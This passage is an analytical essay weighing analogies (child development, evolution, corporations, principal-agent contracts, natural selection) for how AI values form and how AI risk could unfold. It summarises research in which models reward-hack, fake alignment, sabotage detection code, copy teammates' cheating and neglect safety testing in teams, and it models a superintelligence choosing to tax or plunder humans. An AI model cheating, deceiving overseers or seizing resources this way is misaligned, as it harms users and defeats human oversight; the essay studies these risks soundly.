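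One critic argued that people can come to love dogs only because evolution had already given them suitable rewards, and that developers would have to find equivalents for an AI. Pope replied that people blind from birth lack every reward that depends on sight, which would include the sight of a friend's smile, and still grow up with human values. So the process can't depend on getting every reward exactly right. But blind people still have rewards from voices, touch and company, so their case shows only that humans can do without some inborn rewards, not that a developer's substitutes would work.

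### What twins add

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks shard theory leaves too little to the genes. Turner and Pope assume that most brain circuits start out close to random and that genes supply only crude rewards. Miller's evidence comes largely from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes probably account for part of the variation. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that goes with genetic differences. A rough estimate is twice the gap between the two correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.49 and fraternal twins at 0.245, for illustration, the heritability is

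2 × (0.49 − 0.245) = 0.49

and growing up in the same home adds nothing.

Miller cites a 2015 review of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found that heritability averaged 49% and that sharing a home typically had a negligible effect. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. He adds that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, which is the opposite of what he would expect if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else.

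Byrnes finds twin studies convincing too, but he thinks genes can produce these results by changing inborn rewards. In his example, Alice has inborn rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but her childhood is sheltered and she never hears such ideas. When she encounters them as an adult, she finds them appealing. More generally, people take time to find the ways of living that suit their rewards, so heritability should rise with age. Pope also said he already expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values.

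Miller's figures therefore don't refute shard theory, because they measure how much genes matter, while the theory is about how genes act. But they make Pope's optimism a little harder to accept. If Byrnes is right, modest differences in inborn reward can affect adult values more than the home a child grows up in. An AI developer could choose good training data and still get unexpected values from a slightly wrong reward.

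### Would human kindness happen again?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would become kind even if its developers imitated the conditions in which humans became kind. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, they trace friendship to our ancestors' need for allies and romantic love to their mating patterns. These feelings then blurred into a general goodwill, they argue, because evolution took shortcuts at a particular stage. Lions, which have a different history, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

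Another part of the supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, gives a more technical reason. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record. That comes to

3,000,000,000 × 2 / 8 = 750,000,000 bytes

or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. There was no room for a complete guide to when a false friend can get away with it. Genes that built real friends were a simpler way to produce people who looked like good friends. Gradient descent has far more room. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or more than 1,000 times the size of the genome. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a network can store vast numbers of separate conversational patterns and so has much less need of the simple solution. It can predict what a kind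 person would say without being kind, just as it can predict what a drunk person would say without getting drunk.

This argument works less well for brains than for genomes. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, enough to learn when lying is advantageous, yet many people stay honest. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the inborn rewards behind honesty had to fit in the genome, and that an AI has no such rewards. If so, the amount of storage matters less than whether the developers' training signals can replace those rewards. The LessWrong essay on dogs treats large storage capacity as a reason for hope, because a network, unlike a genome, has room for a detailed concept of human welfare.

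Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against loose biological comparisons and recommend only specific, narrow analogies. Gradient descent differs so much from natural selection, they argue, that it would be a stretch to say language models in early 2023 had reached the stage of a small mammal, a lizard or an insect.

### How trained values have generalised

Researchers can now train a model on one kind of behaviour and measure what else changes, as Anthropic did in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task properly. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real tasks where the cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do,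 such as pretending to be aligned and cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

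The evolutionary comparison predicts that a trained system may end up with aims its trainers didn't intend, as this one did, but it doesn't explain why permission to cheat should make a difference. The breeding comparison predicts side effects, as with the pug, but not these particular ones. Childhood fits the effect of permission best, since a child who bluffs in a card game learns something different from a child who lies to a parent. But people don't usually become saboteurs after getting away with some cheating, so this comparison would have predicted a much smaller effect. The result also counts against the idea that networks mainly store separate patterns, because a narrow lesson changed behavior well outside the situations in which it was learned.

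Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for good behaviour that spreads in the same way. Working with older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and this reduced the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. That failure is what one would expect from evolution, since the direct method selected for passing one test. The success of the other methods is closer to childhood, where learning the reasons for a rule can help in situations the rule never mentioned.

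Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, from Anthropic, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is what we would expect from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about storage, but it also fits shard theory, in which values depend on context, at least at first. Researchers could help to distinguish the two explanations by training a model to be honest in more and more kinds of situation and testing it each time in a kind it had never seen. Its honesty in the new situations should rise as the training became more varied if it were acquiring a general value, as a child might, but improve little if it were storing separate patterns.

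## What firms, markets and organisations suggest about AI

A group can behave badly even when most of its members have good values. Tobacco companies, for example, employed ordinary people and did great harm. Some people say that corporations are already misaligned superintelligences, since they can do things no individual can and they pursue profit, which is not the same as human welfare. Some who accept this conclude that corporations are the real danger, while others conclude that superintelligent AI will be as manageable as corporations have been.

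### What keeps corporations manageable

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online reference work on alignment, argues that organisations far outperform their best members only on work that people can divide among themselves. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat a team of players from around the world who chose their moves together over the internet.

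Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a simple model to explain this limit. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100, and about two-thirds of ideas fall between 80 and 120. If a company collects independent ideas and keeps the best, the best of 100 ideas averages about 150 and the best of 1,000 about 165, so ten times as many ideas add only 15 points. Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers may not recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, and it won the game. A company of Go players would probably have rejected that move.

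Hiring more people also doesn't make any of them think faster. Companies get through a lot of work but react slowly, and Miles considers this slowness a big part of why governments can control them. Their staff restrain them too. An executive may turn down a profitable crime for fear of prison, and Arbital notes that even a tobacco company's employees might balk at a plan to turn everyone into paperclips. Companies also face rivals, governments and customers who are about as clever as they are.

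A superintelligent AI might have none of these limits, so the record of corporations is weak evidence of how manageable it would be. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that firms don't grow forever partly because people communicate slowly and most would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to train them not to shirk. Corporations may therefore become harder to control as they replace staff with AI, partly because they will employ fewer people who might refuse to do something terrible.

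### Employers, contracts and rewards

Economists have a more exact way to study organisations whose members want different things. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) needs another (the agent) to act for it, but the agent knows more than the principal or wants something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a goldmine owner who can't see how hard a miner works.

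Some simplified numbers show what this costs the owner. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one-third to two-thirds, but the miner would need $100 to make the effort worthwhile. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to bother. A bonus of b dollars for a good find changes this if

(2/3)b − 100 ≥ (1/3)b

so the bonus must be at least $300. The miner then receives $200 on average for effort that costs $100. The extra $100 is an agency rent, which the owner pays only because the effort is hidden. Rauba and colleagues argue that the same analysis applies when one AI agent delegates work to others, since the supervisor doesn't see everything they see and do.

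But the mine owner has to take the miner's preferences as given, while a developer can change the AI itself. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI has no inherent values, and that its objectives conflict with ours because nobody can specify an objective completely. This account fits a system that does exactly what it is rewarded for. It is less accurate for the Anthropic model that turned to sabotage after learning to cheat, since nobody had rewarded the sabotage.

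In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared incomplete AI objectives to incomplete contracts. No contract covers every situation. A removal firm's contract might mention only speed, but the workers know they shouldn't smash a vase to save time, and a court would probably take the customer's side if they did. Law and custom supply the terms the contract leaves out, but nothing does this for an AI's reward for speed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on AI that can work out implied terms as people do.

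Today's language models know many of these implied terms, but they may not act on them. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code advised a user with marriage troubles to try hiring an assassin. A gap in a coding contract wouldn't lead a human programmer to give that advice. The contract comparison explains why developers can't write down everything they want, but it doesn't predict what a model will learn from an incomplete specification.

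The economist Robin Hanson used agency theory to criticise an account of AI risk by Christiano, in which AI systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want and some come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson read this as predicting enormous agency rents, and objected that economic research on agency problems suggests nothing so extreme. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough for people to lose much of their influence over the future. AI systems could grow rich on those rents, and people would lose influence as their share of the wealth shrank, even if they also grew richer.

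Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economics and concluded that it doesn't count strongly against Christiano. Agency models estimate an agent's rent, meaning what it gains from the job, but they don't predict what it does with those gains. For example, the miner's rent includes his bonus, but not the harm he does if he spends it on a gun and later shoots the owner.

Carlier and Davidson found the models even less useful for an AI far more capable than its principal. Most models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they leave out any catastrophe that comes as a surprise. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Most models also assume somebody can enforce the contract. While people can still enforce contracts, agency theory may help them estimate how much AI systems will gain. These gains,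 or rents, should rise as tasks become harder to monitor and fall if many similar AI systems compete for the same work.

### Would a powerful AI tax people or plunder them?

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an AI so strong that nobody can enforce anything against it. The AI doesn't care about human welfare but wants the zinc that people produce. It can take everything at once, after which people have little reason to produce more, or it can tax them and leave them enough to keep working.

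Let S be what the AI gains from plunder in the first period, s what it gets in each later period, and T what it gets in every period if it taxes instead. Let δ be the value it places on next period's gains as a fraction of this period's. Taxing is at least as good as plunder when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI could grab today, and the left-hand side reflects what it would lose later. Thompson expects a digital system to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and therefore to choose taxation.

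Whether an AI prefers to tax people or plunder them depends on how much it values future gains. Suppose, as an invented example, that people produce 100(1 − t) when the AI taxes them at rate t. The AI collects 100t(1 − t), which is highest at a rate of 50%, when people produce 50 and it takes 25. Plunder yields 100 once and nothing afterwards. If the AI values next period's gains at a fraction δ of this period's, taxing for ever is worth 25/(1 − δ), so it prefers to tax if δ is above 0.75.

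Suppose that after plundering people, the AI could use their land, energy and factories itself. If this earned it 10 a period, the threshold would rise from 75% to about 83%. At 20 a period, it would be about 94%. At 25 a period, plundering would be better for the AI however patient it was, because it would have the same income as from taxing and an extra 75 at the start.

Thompson excludes this last case by assuming that taxing always yields more per period than whatever follows plunder. Thompson's reason is comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything might leave mining to them and spend its effort on something more valuable. But people also use land and energy that could run more machines, and comparative advantage doesn't show that they produce more than the AI could make from those resources. The argument therefore depends on assuming that people are useful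 enough to the AI, which looks less secure the more capable the AI is.

Thompson also considers people who flee to a rival AI, or who refuse to produce much unless the AI pays in advance. Again, both strategies work only if the AI wants what people make. Even where the model holds, it is only partly reassuring, because Thompson accepts that it could describe slavery under a patient owner who keeps people healthy so that they produce more.

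### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Thompson hopes that rivalry between AIs would protect people. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition would instead make AI more dangerous by subjecting it to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich explain his argument in *The Selfish Machine*: natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that their differences affect how many copies they leave, and that the copies inherit those differences. AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies and governments will adopt whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and Hendrycks expects those systems to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

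Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet the three conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. In the wild, an animal that looks after itself usually leaves more offspring, but people select AI systems for other traits, much as breeders select dogs. Competition between airlines has made flying safer because passengers care about safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich would expect selfish AI if systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. They add that human control doesn't guarantee safety, since an army might select AI systems for being lethal.

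The airline example depends on customers noticing failures. Nobody can hide a plane crash, but a customer may not notice that an AI has cheated on a task, and an AI that harms other people may still please its customer. In these cases, competition could favour the behaviour Hendrycks fears even though people make every choice.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They object that an AI would have no reason to hide anything unless it were already selfish. Anthropic's cheating model weakens this objection, because it began pretending to be aligned without generations of selection for selfishness. This supports Hendrycks's worry about deceptive AI, although the deception came from training rather than natural selection.

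### Experiments on groups of AI agents

Researchers can now test whether the familiar failures of human organisations occur in groups of AI agents. One such failure is diffusion of responsibility, where everyone leaves a problem for somebody else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would therefore cost at least

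(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

a patient, so the agents had to sacrifice one goal to some extent. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model, and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. But on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Developers therefore can't use a model's general ability to predict how safely it will work in a team.

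On the sepsis task, agents in Mythos Preview teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Once the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system often helped, and adding a written safety specification worked best.

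The agents' behaviour looks much like diffusion of responsibility among people, but it may have had a different cause. A person might keep quiet for fear of embarrassment or blame, while the agents tended to stay within their assigned tasks, which is partly what developers train them to do. The explanation was also weaker on the news task, where testing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

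*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the teams did worse in every setting. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader helped, as one would expect if no agent had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

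In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and often ignored one user's request, such as ordering only a side dish. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases. Opus 5 teams honoured the request about 47% of the time with a leader in charge of the final order and 46% without one, but 73% when the software stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Somebody who saw only the poor results might have blamed diffusion of responsibility in both settings. When AI and human groups produce the same outcome, researchers have a reason to look for the human cause in AI, but they need to change that cause and see whether the outcome changes too.

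Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among colleagues, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents were told not to cheat and given programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass. Agents using the main model cheated 7% of the time when working alone, but 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

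People also break rules more readily when they see others get away with it, and Vaid suggests that the agents likewise took acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports this explanation. But 68% is still high, and the teammate's code also showed agents how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly, so both explanations are probably partly right.

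The effect was also less lasting than a change in a person's character would be. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

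Groups of AI agents can also have problems that human groups mostly avoid, because the agents may all run on the same model, whereas a company's employees differ from one another. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. With a model called Sol, groups completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each received a different number. The different numbers probably helped by stopping the agents from all making the same choice. Gemini agents also improved, but Haiku agents did not.
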